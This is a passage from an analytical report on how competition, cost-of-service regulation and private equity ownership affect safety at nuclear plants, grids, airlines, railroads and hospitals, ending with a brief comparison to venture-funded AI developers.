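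Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, modeled how quickly an owner would install safety equipment that regulators had required without setting a deadline. If every reactor owed $5 million after an accident anywhere in the industry, an average owner would wait 3.8 years. Raising the payment to $65 million shortened the wait only to about 3.6 years, but a 30 percent discount for owners who had installed the equipment shortened it to less than 1.7 years. These results depend on guesses about accident risks and costs, but they suggest that charging dangerous plants more than safe ones shortens the wait much more than raising the charge for everyone.

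Many serious accidents still cost the owner more than the public. Claims and litigation after Three Mile Island came to about $71 million, whereas Dubin and Rothwell put the cleanup alone at $1 billion. State regulators let the utility charge customers for replacement electricity, but not for interest on the money it borrowed to buy that electricity. An accident on that scale frightens shareholders. Limited liability matters most for disasters that would cost more than the company is worth.

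### What cost-of-service regulation changes

Suppose instead that the reactor's owner is a monopoly under cost-of-service regulation, and that customers eventually receive nine-tenths of any savings and bear nine-tenths of any ordinary losses. Skipping the generator test would then gain the owner $0.1 million, and a 60-day breakdown would cost it $6 million. The break-even risk is still 1 in 60, but the owner has only a tenth as much at stake.

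Regulated owners can neglect upkeep more easily because they keep less of the money it saves. Suppose that reorganizing the maintenance department would prevent ten days of breakdowns a year, worth $10 million. A competitive owner would keep all of that, but a regulated owner would keep only $1 million. If the reorganization means a year of arguments that managers would pay $2 million to avoid, only the competitive owner will reorganize. Rasmussen's pressure toward less effort can therefore be strong even where the pressure to cut costs is weak.

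The shortcut that risks a $200 billion disaster works out differently, and the result depends on who pays after an accident.

| Who decides | Gain from the shortcut | Expected loss from disaster | Takes the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone weighing all costs to society | $1 million | $20 million | No |
| Competitive owner | $1 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Regulated owner whose shareholders bear its accident losses | $0.1 million | $0.5 million | No |
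| Regulated owner whose customers bear nine-tenths of its accident losses | $0.1 million | $0.05 million | Yes |

Cost-of-service regulation therefore helps prevent disasters if customers pay for precautions and shareholders pay for accidents. Dubin and Rothwell likewise concluded that owners install safety systems sooner when they can recover the cost from customers, but have less reason to avoid accidents when this insulation extends to accident costs.

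### What competition should do to safety

As US states prepared to open their electricity markets, some policymakers feared that profit-seeking nuclear plant owners would ignore safety, while others expected them to work hard to avoid costly shutdowns (Hausman, 2011, *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also raised concerns about public health and safety in its *Final Policy Statement on the Restructuring and Economic Deregulation* (1997).

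Both camps could be right about different failures. Competition should reduce failures that are frequent and cost the owner money, such as breakdowns that stop a reactor. It may also make rare disasters more likely when their costs fall mostly on other people.

The prediction about breakdowns is much easier to test than the one about disasters, which are rare. Dubin and Rothwell cite an NRC estimate from the 1980s that a reactor had a 0.03 percent chance of a core meltdown each year. At that rate, 95 reactors would have a 57 percent chance of running for 20 years without one. If competition doubled the risk at half of them, the chance would still be 43 percent. Twenty years without a meltdown would therefore be very weak evidence about whether competition had made one more likely, so researchers have to rely mostly on smaller events.

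Smaller events are a good guide to disasters if they share causes. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, note that most unplanned outages begin with a sudden reactor shutdown, which puts extreme stress on equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident. An owner that prevents breakdowns to protect its profits therefore also makes a disaster less likely. In the invented example, suppose the shortcut adds a 1 in 100 chance of the 60-day breakdown as well as the 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. The competitive owner now expects to lose $1.1 million and refuses the shortcut.

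Dekker doubts that this holds in very safe systems. He argues that accidents in Western commercial aviation arise from normal work, without a series of reportable incidents first. Nobody at Alaska Airlines would have reported a greasing schedule that followed the rules. But his example is a single airline, and a reactor's sudden shutdowns are easier to count than gradual wear on a hidden nut, so the connection may well be stronger in nuclear power.

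Some precautions do almost nothing to prevent breakdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* gives the example of a $15 million filter on the vents of a reactor's containment building. The filter would reduce the radioactive material that escapes in a severe accident, but it wouldn't help the plant sell more electricity. The group, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, complains that installing one wouldn't lower the owner's liability premium either. A competitive owner therefore has little financial reason to buy the filter unless a regulator insists. Hausman says that even the incentive to prevent breakdowns relies heavily on a regulator able to shut down an unsafe plant.

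## What happened when protected industries were opened to competition?

At the end of 1998, traditional utilities owned every nuclear reactor in the United States. By 2007 they had sold 48 of the 103 to companies that competed in wholesale electricity markets and had no captive customers to cover their costs. Most of the others stayed with price-regulated utilities. The sold reactors kept their designs, and the NRC continued to inspect both groups. Researchers could therefore compare the groups before and after one lost its insulation from competition, which is probably as close to an experiment as this subject will get.

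### Reactors that changed owners

The sold reactors produced more electricity. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, associate deregulation and the mergers that followed with a 10 percent improvement in operating performance, mostly because outages became shorter. In a 2011 draft that used monthly output back to 1970, they valued the extra power at about $2.5 billion a year. The sold reactors tended to perform worse than the others in the 1980s and 1990s but performed better in every year from 2003 to 2009. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) replicated the gain in output with more years of data.

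Theory predicts this for failures that cost the owner money. An independent owner of a typical two-reactor plant lost about $120,000, nearly all of it profit, for every hour the plant was idle.

Running reactors for more of the year might have made them less safe. Hausman tested this using difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Suppose, with invented figures, that malfunctions per year fell from 1.2 to 0.6 at sold reactors and from 1.1 to 0.8 at unsold ones. The estimated effect of the sale is the extra drop of 0.3 at the sold reactors. This estimate is right if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sale.

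Hausman examined "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), fires, the NRC's more serious enforcement actions, and workers' radiation exposure. The analysis allowed for national trends and differences in plant technology and size. On all four measures, the sold plants improved relative to the others, even though they were generating more power. Hausman calls the estimates noisy, because unsafe events are rare, but got similar results from several versions of the analysis. Hausman concluded that safety at the competitive plants had been, if anything, better.

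Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalyzed the initiating events and disagreed. After they corrected what they considered problems with the data and methods, the effect of a sale was much smaller and less significant. When they left out 2008 and 2009, or used only data from before 2008, the effect was consistently indistinguishable from zero. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, replied to their objections in two pages.

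A benefit that depends on two particular years is weak evidence that competition makes reactors safer. Those years may matter because new managers can take several years to improve a plant, but the result may also be due to chance. Lei and Tsai's result doesn't show that the sold plants became more dangerous, which critics of the sales had feared. In their 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram also found fewer automatic emergency shutdowns after sales. If the sales had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9 times in 100. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out an increase of more than 5 percent. It is therefore doubtful that safety improved, but these everyday measures probably did not get much worse.

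The new owners also earned high profits. Davis and Wolfram cite fuel costs of about $7 per megawatt-hour for nuclear power, $23 for coal and $48 for natural gas, when wholesale electricity typically sold for $60. A company with that advantage can compete and still afford backup equipment, such as a spare pump. Gas later became much cheaper, and some reactors in competitive markets closed because they had become unprofitable. The sales therefore tested the effect of competition on owners with high profits, which is a much easier test than competition on thin margins.

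These data cannot measure the risk of a meltdown. By the end of 2009, the sold reactors had run for roughly 350 reactor-years under their new owners (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for a year) without a meltdown. Even if the sales had raised the risk to ten times the NRC's 1980s estimate, there would have been about a 35 percent chance of seeing none in that time. Hausman acknowledges having to presume that plants with fewer small events also have a lower risk of disaster.

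### Millstone before the sale

A comparison that starts on the date of sale can also miss earlier harm, because a utility expecting competition may cut costs years before it faces any. *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (MacAvoy and Rosenthal, 2005) traces the troubles at Northeast Utilities' three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut to the company's strategy of holding down nuclear spending to prepare for a competitive market.

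In March 1996, *Time* put two of Millstone's critics on its cover. One, the engineer George Galatis, had objected that workers at the oldest reactor were moving hot fuel into a storage pool sooner than the reactor's license allowed, a practice that shortened refueling shutdowns. By the end of that month all three reactors were out of service, and the NRC later required its commissioners to vote before any could restart. One reactor restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but the oldest never did. The shutdown cost Northeast Utilities more than a billion dollars. In 1999 its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC about operator training.

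Millstone had no serious accident, so nobody can say how close it came to one. But it is good evidence that the prospect of competition can erode safety even while a company still has captive customers. The same thing seemed to happen on a smaller scale at a well-run plant that Marcus and Nichols studied under the pseudonym Medallion Juncture. Millstone's owner also misjudged its own interests, since the savings were tiny compared with the cost of the shutdown. The shutdown cost so much because the NRC refused to let the reactors run. With a weaker regulator, the strategy might have looked successful for much longer.

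Long outages before the sales complicate the comparison of sold and unsold reactors. Davis and Wolfram found that ten reactors had outages of at least a year between 1996 and 1998, after NRC inspectors identified dozens of problems, and that utilities later sold seven of the ten. If a plant neglects maintenance because competition is coming and recovers under a new owner, a before-and-after study counts the neglect as part of the regulated period and the recovery as a benefit of competition. Davis and Wolfram repeated their analysis without the reactors that had long outages and found similar gains in output, so recovery from those outages can't explain most of the increase in electricity output.

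Its effect on the safety results is harder to judge. A long outage may make the earlier record look better on sudden shutdowns, because an idle reactor can't have one, and worse on enforcement actions. Davis and Wolfram also left out Millstone's oldest reactor because they studied only reactors still operating in 2000. That is reasonable in a study of later output, but it excludes one of the worst results of preparing for competition.

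### The grid between the companies

Opening a market to competition can also create risks beyond those from any one owner's cost-cutting. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so the plant needs electricity for cooling, which normally comes from the grid. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off grid power and the tsunami then destroyed the backup generators.

Tsai, in *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, studied cases from 1990 to 2011 in which grid trouble forced a US reactor to shut down or cut off its outside power. Both became more likely after an area set up a wholesale market and handed its grid to an independent operator. The increase was significant in summer, when grids are under most strain. Tsai found no sign that companies had neglected their power lines or that workers were making more mistakes. The increase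 came mostly from disturbances that nobody had planned for, as more electricity traveled longer distances in the new markets, so even a perfectly maintained reactor could face this risk.

The best-known test of a restructured grid took place in California. Until the late 1990s, three large utilities, including PG&E, generated most of the state's power and ran their own lines. Under restructuring, they sold many of their plants, and in 1998 a nonprofit, the California Independent System Operator, took over most of the high-voltage grid. It had to match supply to demand from moment to moment but owned no power plants.

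Both safety theories from the start of this report gave reasons to expect the new grid to fail. On Perrow's view, dividing a tightly coupled system among many firms made it even more complex. The grid had also lost much of what the Berkeley researchers found at their sites, such as spare capacity, stable routines and a single organization in charge. In 2000 and 2001 power became scarce, wholesale prices rose sharply, and PG&E's utility went bankrupt.

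Yet California's power supply was mostly uninterrupted. Operators ordered rolling blackouts on six days in 2001, and customers lost about 14,000 megawatt-hours. The state used roughly 250 million megawatt-hours that year, so the loss equaled about half an hour of average use.

Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004), in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, studied how the control room managed this. When operators had plenty of reserves, they could work "just in case", with spare power ready. When conditions changed quickly, they worked "just in time", combining whatever generators and lines they had at the last moment. With few options left, they worked "just for now", using quick fixes that could limit their next move or cause further errors. As a last resort, they ordered customers' power cut to bring demand down to supply. The operators were reliable because they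 could switch between these modes, and they depended more on experience and constant phone calls than on fixed procedures.

Operators worked under strain for months, with little margin, in conditions that earlier grid managers would have treated as a rare emergency. The state also spent billions of dollars on power to keep the system supplied, and that money served as slack, although no staffing plan included it.

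California is therefore good evidence against the idea that reliable service needs a single, stable organization with ample reserves, but weaker evidence against the need for insulation. The grid operator was a nonprofit that recovered its costs from the grid's users and couldn't lose them to a cheaper rival. Regional standards still required it to keep minimum reserves. The people in its control room, who made the riskiest minute-to-minute decisions, were still quite well protected from the competition that had transformed the companies around them.

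### Airlines after 1978

US airlines lost more of their protection. Before 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. *Effects of Deregulation on Safety* (Bier et al., 2001), a study for the NRC, reports that between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from firms that wanted to start scheduled domestic service, and granted none. The board also kept weak airlines out of bankruptcy, for example by giving them first choice of profitable routes. Congress removed these controls in 1978 but left the FAA in charge of safety.

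Flying continued to get safer after US airlines were opened to competition. Airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1960 and 2 in 1999, while flying six times as many miles, so fatal accidents per mile fell by about 98 percent (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *U.S. Air Carrier Safety Data*). But the rate had fallen by 92 percent by 1975, so most of the improvement came while airlines were still protected. Longer periods are a better guide than single years, since there was one fatal accident in 1980 and seven in 1985. The Flight Safety Foundation's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020) reports 71 fatal accidents from 1983 to 2000 and 23 from 2001 to 2017, or one for every 16.3 million flight hours in the later period.

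Airlines' safety record is a serious problem for the claim that high reliability requires insulation from competition. Airlines run a hazardous technology at full demand, have competed on price for decades, and have often gone bankrupt, yet they crash very rarely. Better aircraft and air traffic control explain much of the improvement in safety, which might have been even faster without deregulation. But if competition made high reliability impossible, the effect should be visible in crash rates by now.

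Bier and colleagues cite figures showing that in the first six years after airline deregulation, the rate of accidents from equipment failure was less than a third of its earlier level. Between 1986 and 1988, that rate rose by about half and the rate of pilot-error accidents doubled, although both stayed below their levels before deregulation. Traffic had grown so fast that large airlines were hiring much less experienced pilots.

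Some of the cost-cutting appears to have been harmless. Airlines ran engines longer between major overhauls, and the engines failed no more often. This suggests the protected airlines had been doing more maintenance than they needed. Each overhaul also gives a mechanic a chance to make a mistake. Other cuts were reckless. The government fined Eastern Airlines $9.5 million for maintenance violations in 1985 and 1986, and prosecutors later charged staff with falsifying maintenance records. But Eastern was already short of money before deregulation.

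New airlines were a particular worry. By one estimate that Bier and colleagues cite, a passenger's risk of death was 1 in 870,000 flights on new jet airlines and 1 in 11.8 million on long-established ones. But the figure for new airlines came from only three fatal accidents, and one involved a former charter company with long experience of flying jets. A later government study, covering 1990 to 1994, is more convincing because it counted all accidents. It found 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures at new airlines and 0.36 at established ones. The extra risk at new airlines appeared after the first year, perhaps because their fleets were growing faster than their ability to manage them.

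### Profit and accidents

If competition harms safety mainly by leaving some companies short of money, unprofitable airlines should have more accidents. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested this with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) with its accidents the following year, controlling for the number and length of its flights, its experience and other conditions.

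A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher predicted 7.4 percent fewer airline accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The uncertainty is large, with a 95 percent range from a fall of about 14 percent to a rise of less than 1 percent. But the link became stronger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years. That makes it less likely that the link exists only because good managers are good at both profit and safety.

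The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines in the study, where a profit margin 5 points higher predicted roughly 10 to 13 percent fewer accidents, and there was no clear effect among the largest. The accident data weren't precise enough to prove that size mattered, so Rose also looked at incidents, hazards that didn't result in an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, each extra point of margin predicted 4 to 8 percent fewer incidents at the smaller airlines. At the largest airlines, higher profits went with more reported incidents, which might reflect more honest reporting rather than more danger.

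Rose found no increase in accident risk after 1978. Both results can be true, because deregulation may leave the average airline as safe as before while pushing a few weak ones into trouble. Profits became much more uneven, and the protected system had never let the weakest airlines fail. Rose suggests that FAA inspectors might use the finding to decide where to focus.

Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 points to a different kind of pressure, the pressure to meet targets. According to BYU, the university that announced the work, airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than their targets. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its target, presumably because a small saving might be enough to reach it. This fits the NRC's worry about sharp thresholds in payments for reactor output. It also suggests that a comfortable company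 may take risks to meet a target, and that protection from rivals wouldn't necessarily prevent this.

### Railroads that protection made poorer

Price regulation did not insulate American railroads from competition. From 1887 a federal commission oversaw their rates, and it made them keep running lines that had lost most of their traffic. They still had to compete with trucks, pipelines and river barges, and the commission made it hard for them to cut prices in response. By 1970 the Penn Central, a fifth of the industry, was bankrupt.

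Savage (2003) argues in *Deregulation and Safety* that America's railroad safety problems came before deregulation. Railroads short of money stopped investing in their track while freight cars were getting heavier, and derailments from broken rails rose sharply. Between 1975 and 1978, the rate of accidents caused by track defects rose by two-thirds. Congress loosened price controls in 1976 and again in 1980, and the railroads became profitable. Spending on track rose, and the rate of these accidents eventually fell to about a quarter of its peak.

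The safety regulator had also grown stronger. A 1970 law gave the Federal Railroad Administration power over all areas of railroad safety, and the agency wrote detailed track standards and hired inspectors to enforce them. The railroads credited their new profits for the improvement, but the regulators replied that the companies "simply had the money" to respond to the agency. Savage found that spending and inspections rose so closely together that their effects are hard to separate statistically. Railroads also began sorting fewer cars in yards, where most collisions and derailments happen, but this explains only part of the improvement.

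Evans reviewed rail restructuring in Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan, Great Britain and the European Union, and found no evidence that it had harmed safety, though few studies were available. The American railroads had lacked spare resources, and their experience suggests that removing price controls can help safety when those controls keep a company poor.

Downsizing still harmed safety. Bier and colleagues report that railroads cut employment in half after deregulation, and that federal investigators later cited fatigue and inadequate staffing as contributing factors in major accidents. Better track can mask this harm in the overall accident figures.

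### British reactors and the regulators who stayed

The British state owned the country's nuclear plants, so they began with more protection than America's. It opened the electricity industry to competition from 1990 and sold its newer reactors to investors in 1996. Bier and colleagues found that competition made plant managers pay closer attention to equipment reliability and to the rules. The companies also cut many jobs and relied more on contractors, and safety inspectors worried that too few people still knew how the plants worked. Such a loss of knowledge doesn't show up in a count of breakdowns until something unusual happens.

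The British plants remained partly insulated from competition after privatization because the government gave the industry extensive subsidies. Bier and colleagues think staff cuts might otherwise have gone further.

In each of the three industries that Bier and colleagues studied, governments removed economic controls but kept a safety regulator. Governments did the same when US utilities sold their reactors. These cases can therefore show whether a company can stay safe under competition when inspectors are watching, but they offer almost no evidence about competition without inspectors. Bier and colleagues also warn that the improvements may not carry over to other industries, because all three had advantages unrelated to competition, such as better aircraft or new profits.

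The regulators prepared differently for competition. The FAA's staff and budget were cut around the time of airline deregulation, and it later found that it had too few people for the extra work. Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate expected its workload to grow and hired a few more inspectors in advance. After staff cuts at nuclear companies caused problems, it added a condition to reactor licenses that required companies to show they could stay safe before making large organizational changes, including further job cuts.

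## What happened to patients when investors bought hospitals?

A hospital loses far less money when a patient falls or catches an infection than a reactor's owner loses in a breakdown. Private equity firms buy companies, often with debt, and aim to resell them at a profit within a few years. They have bought hundreds of American hospitals. A hospital keeps its building, neighborhood and local rivals when it changes hands, so these purchases largely separate the effects of investor pressure from those of competition for customers.

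However, many of the hospitals already had shareholders. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health for Medicaid* (Jiao, 2025) covers 66 purchases, 45 of which involved hospitals that were already for-profit. The research therefore mostly measures what happens when investor pressure increases, not when it first appears.

### How a buyout changes the incentives

In a leveraged buyout, the fund buys the hospital partly with borrowed money, which the hospital has to repay. According to ACHI (2025), an Arkansas health policy center, the fund usually plans to cut costs, change the management, favor services that bring in revenue, and resell the hospital within three to seven years.

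As an invented example, suppose a hospital makes $20 million a year before interest, and buyers will pay ten times that, or $200 million. A fund puts in $60 million and borrows the other $140 million. If it cuts the yearly payroll by $4 million and nothing else changes, the hospital makes $24 million a year and can be sold for $240 million. After selling it and repaying the loan, the fund has $100 million, a gain of 67 percent, ignoring profits and interest in the meantime. Without the loan, the gain would have been 20 percent. Each dollar cut from the yearly payroll adds ten dollars to the resale price, as long as the next buyer can't tell whether the lost staff mattered.

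Interest on the loan also takes $11.2 million a year that the hospital could have spent in an emergency. If profit falls to $8 million in a bad year, a hospital without debt will manage, but this one can't pay its lenders in full.

In 2016 Steward Health Care, a hospital chain owned by the private equity firm Cerberus, sold its medical properties, in part to pay down debt and repay Cerberus, according to Harvard Magazine's *Private Equity in Medicine and the Quality of Care* (2024). Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 with 30 hospitals and a $750 million debt it couldn't pay. It had earlier been a favorite example of the good that private equity could do because it performed so well in a Medicare savings program, according to *An Update on Impacts of Private Equity Ownership in Health Care* (2024). Steward is only one chain, so neither its early success nor its bankruptcy is strong evidence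 about the average purchase.

Zirui Song, a health policy researcher at Harvard, and colleagues found in 2024 that private equity firms tend to buy hospitals in better financial health, which can carry more debt. Defenders of these deals argue that a fund's cash and managers can save a struggling hospital, but the finding suggests that struggling hospitals are not the usual targets. Such hospitals do need help, as 148 rural hospitals in the US have closed or stopped providing inpatient care since 2010.

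### Falls and infections

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 259 similar hospitals that they had not bought. It used records of 4.8 million hospital stays from 2009 to 2019 covered by Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans. It counted falls, bedsores, infections and other usually preventable harms that patients suffered during those stays.

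After a purchase, these harms rose by 25.4 percent relative to the comparison hospitals, or by 4.6 per 10,000 stays (95 percent confidence interval, 2.0 to 7.2). Falls rose by 27 percent. Bloodstream infections from central lines, tubes that staff insert into a large vein, rose by 38 percent, although the hospitals inserted 16 percent fewer lines. This implies that infections per line rose by roughly 64 percent. Infections after surgery doubled, but the number of operations was too small to rule out chance.

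The increase seems unlikely to come from new managers recording more of what went wrong, because Medicare doesn't pay more when a patient develops one of these conditions, and it reduces payments to hospitals that do badly on them. The harms increased even though owners had some financial reason to prevent them, so the penalty was probably small next to the savings.

Deaths in the hospital fell slightly, by 0.2 percentage points from 3.5 percent. But the hospitals were sending 12 percent more patients elsewhere, and the patients they admitted were slightly younger and less likely to be poor. Thirty days after discharge, the difference in deaths was no longer statistically significant. Kannan and colleagues caution that their results "do not imply causation", because funds choose which hospitals to buy, possibly for reasons the data don't include.

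### Deaths in the emergency department

In 2025, Kannan, Song and three other researchers studied emergency departments and intensive care units by comparing 49 hospitals that private equity firms had bought with 293 matched hospitals. Miller reports in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity* that spending on salaries fell by 18 percent in emergency departments and 16 percent in intensive care units, relative to the comparison group. The number of full-time employees across the whole hospital fell by 11.6 percent.

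Before investors bought the hospitals, about 52 Medicare patients died for every 10,000 emergency visits. Afterward, there were seven more deaths per 10,000 visits than expected from the trend at comparison hospitals, a difference equal to 13 percent of the earlier rate. The data cover about a million visits to the acquired hospitals, so if half came after the purchases, there would have been roughly 350 additional deaths. Part of the gap arose because emergency deaths fell at the comparison hospitals, a decline the acquired hospitals did not share, according to Medical Economics' *Less staff, greater mortality in private equity hospital emergency departments*.

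According to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*, salary spending in intensive care units fell by almost as much, but deaths there did not change significantly.

### Did the staff cuts cause the deaths?

Most of an emergency department's spare capacity is its staff. Suppose five nurses can look after 20 patients, and they usually have 15. If one nurse leaves, the other four can still look after 16, so on most nights the department runs as before and the fifth nurse seems unnecessary. But on a night with 20 patients, four patients have no nurse to look after them.

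The other changes fit this explanation. Transfers from emergency departments to other hospitals rose by 4 percent, transfers from intensive care rose by 10 percent, and the transferred patients tended to be sicker, according to *ER Deaths Increase After Hospitals Are Purchased By Private Equity Firms* (2025). A hospital short of nurses would send away the patients who need the most attention. Deaths rose among patients who stayed in the emergency department, though they were probably healthier on average. The transfers may also explain why intensive care deaths didn't rise, if the patients most likely to die were transferred and died elsewhere.

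But the comparison measures the effect of the whole purchase, and staffing wasn't the only thing that changed. New owners may also replace managers, suppliers and equipment. Hospitals can also spend less on salaries by cutting pay or using a cheaper mix of staff, without having fewer people at the bedside. The researchers didn't compare private equity purchases with other takeovers, so some of the harm might come from the disruption of any change in ownership. Miller calls staffing the "likely explanation", while Patient Safety Learning's summary *Hospital staffing and patient outcomes after private equity acquisition* (2025) uses the weaker phrase "may explain".

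Staff cuts are the most plausible cause of the extra deaths after investors bought hospitals, but the evidence that deaths rose is much better than the evidence about why. It would help to know whether deaths rose most where owners cut the most staff, and whether they fell again when staff returned.

The second test may be possible. *Financial Health After Private Equity Hospitals Are Sold* (Kannan and Song, 2025) found that the first private equity owners, excluding one unusual chain, cut spending by $586 per bed per day. When those owners sold to a second private equity firm, spending rose by $316 more than when they sold to another kind of for-profit company. The second private equity owners may have been restoring staff or just paying more rent. The study had only 18 hospitals in each group and no data on patients, so we can't tell from it whether care improved.

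### Studies that found less harm

Other researchers have found either no increase in deaths or a decrease. In *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, Cerullo, Yang and colleagues (2022) followed Medicare patients with one of five serious conditions between 2001 and 2018, including those at 257 hospitals that private equity firms had bought. Among heart attack patients, the 30-day death rate fell by 1.4 percentage points more at these hospitals than elsewhere, a result that held after they corrected for testing many outcomes. For stroke, heart failure, pneumonia and chronic lung disease, the purchases had no detectable effect on deaths.

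More than half of those 257 hospitals belonged to a single chain, the Hospital Corporation of America (HCA), which private equity firms bought in 2006. At the other hospitals, heart attack deaths fell by an estimated 1.1 points, but the range ran from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 0.5, so the improvement there may be real but is unconfirmed. The two studies that found harm left out HCA because it was bought before their data began. The findings therefore largely describe different hospitals and conflict less than they seem to. HCA's first private equity owners were still its largest shareholders years later, which is unusual. Keeping their stake longer might have made them more careful, but a single chain is weak evidence for that.

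*Private Equity in the Hospital Industry* (Gao, Sevilir and Kim, 2023) offers another way to reconcile the results. It found that the number of core medical workers fell after a purchase but eventually returned to its earlier level, while cuts to administrative jobs and pay lasted. That pattern would put patients in the most danger in the first few years, the period Kannan's two studies cover. The paper's later version, in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, reports lower patient satisfaction but no evidence of more deaths or readmissions. This is the best evidence that owners can cut a hospital's payroll without increasing patient deaths, provided that most of the lasting cuts are administrative.

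Jiao found no significant change in severe complications, low-risk caesareans or length of stay after investors bought a hospital, among deliveries covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. But the acquired hospitals' share of local Medicaid births fell by 12 percent, and the estimated drop was larger in states where Medicaid pays much less than private insurers. The purchases seem to have affected which patients the hospitals treated more than the care they provided. About half the purchases were in 2018, which left only two years of later data for those hospitals.

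*Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) compared 24,397 Medicare patients whose doctors' practices were bought by private equity firms with five times as many similar patients. It found no meaningful change in hospital stays, and emergency visits fell by 1.4 percent. Lost slack would plausibly do less damage in primary care because a doctor's office, unlike an emergency department, can usually ask a patient to come back tomorrow. But the comparison ran for only 18 months after each purchase, and neglected diabetes or high blood pressure may take longer than that to put someone in the hospital.

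La Forgia and McDevitt (2025), in *How Should We Assess Quality of Health Care Services in Organizations Owned*, conclude from studies like these that private equity has no universally good or bad effect. That is a fair reading of health care as a whole, but the evidence on hospitals leans toward harm, at least early on. Diaz and colleagues (2025) reported more deaths after common operations. *Patient Care Experience Worse After Private Equity Acquisition of Hospitals* (2025) found that patients at 73 acquired hospitals rated their care worse than before.

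All of these results depend on knowing which hospitals private equity firms bought, and the lists are poor. Kim, Naslund and colleagues (2026), in *A practitioner's guide to using data on private equity hospital acquisitions*, combined six commercial databases and found many deals that earlier researchers missed. By their count, the emergency department study could have included 112 acquired hospitals instead of 49. Some of the missing hospitals may have ended up in the comparison group, which would hide part of any harm. The 49 could also be unrepresentative, in which case the true average effect might be better or worse. Researchers should rerun the main studies on the fuller list, which is now public.

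### How many hospitals, and for how long

Private equity firms owned fewer than 4 percent of short-term acute care hospitals in 2024, down from a peak of just under 7 percent in 2011 (Savat, 2026, *Private equity owns less than 4% of U.S. hospitals, WashU research finds*). Most Americans live in areas where they own none. The researchers, at Washington University in St. Louis and elsewhere, did not assess whether care got better or worse.

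A month later, the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a watchdog group, put the figure at 11.9 percent of private hospitals, or more than 500 (Heath, 2026, *12% of U.S. hospitals are owned by private equity*). Unlike the university's percentage, the group's leaves public hospitals out of the denominator. The group also probably counted rehabilitation and other specialist hospitals, which the university excluded.

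The Washington University team also found that private equity firms typically keep a hospital for less than five years. Like the manager who cut the second pharmacist, the firms may be gone before much of the harm appears. Some harm appears sooner, however, because hospitals are busy and patients are fragile. For the same reason, researchers could measure it within three years, which they could never do with meltdowns.

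Two findings suggest that investor ownership changes a hospital more if the hospital was better protected before. Gao and colleagues found that the lasting administrative cuts were concentrated in hospitals that had been nonprofit. In Jiao's data, the share of Medicaid births fell by 15 percent at nonprofits and 6 percent at for-profit hospitals. Both findings are what one would expect if nonprofits had been insulated from investors and then lost that protection, though neither measures safety.

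### From hospitals to venture-funded companies

The hospitals in the 2023 study were not highly reliable even before investors bought them. They had about 18 preventable harms per 10,000 Medicare stays, whereas carrier crews made an estimated one serious error per million cable settings. The hospital studies therefore show that investors can make an ordinary organization less safe. A highly reliable one might resist better, because its staff would notice and report the first signs of trouble, or it might become less safe by a wider margin, because it has more slack for a new owner to remove.

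Unlike a buyout investor, a venture investor typically buys a minority stake in a young company, and the money funds the company's growth. Within private equity, Kim and colleagues distinguish buyouts, which bring full control and heavy debt, from growth investments, which provide capital without full control. Venture investors back even younger companies and hold their stakes for longer, according to the Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Healthcare Deals 2024 in Review*.

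Venture-funded companies, including many AI developers, are therefore less likely to face demands to cut their equivalent of nurses. They may have plenty of staff and money but very little time. Suppose a company's value triples every year. A safety test that delays its growth by three months leaves it worth about 24 percent less on any given date. If the company would otherwise be worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $2.4 billion, while twenty extra safety engineers at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year. An investor could be willing to pay for the engineers and still object to the delay.

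None of these hospital studies measured pressure to grow quickly, so they are a poor guide to how strongly venture investors would object. They are more useful where hospital investors and venture investors are alike. Both hope to sell to a buyer who can see revenue much more easily than safety margins, and neither bears most of the harm when a patient or member of the public gets hurt.

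## Does public ownership or monopoly keep an organization safe?

NASA lost two shuttles despite its insulation from market competition, so insulation doesn't guarantee safety. But two accidents are too few to show what usually erodes safety when market pressure isn't the cause. The US government's nuclear weapons laboratories are a useful case because nobody competes to sell what they make and their inspectors have complained publicly for decades. PG&E's gas pipes and power lines are a second case, since the company was a protected monopoly that also had shareholders to pay.

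### Who runs the weapons laboratories

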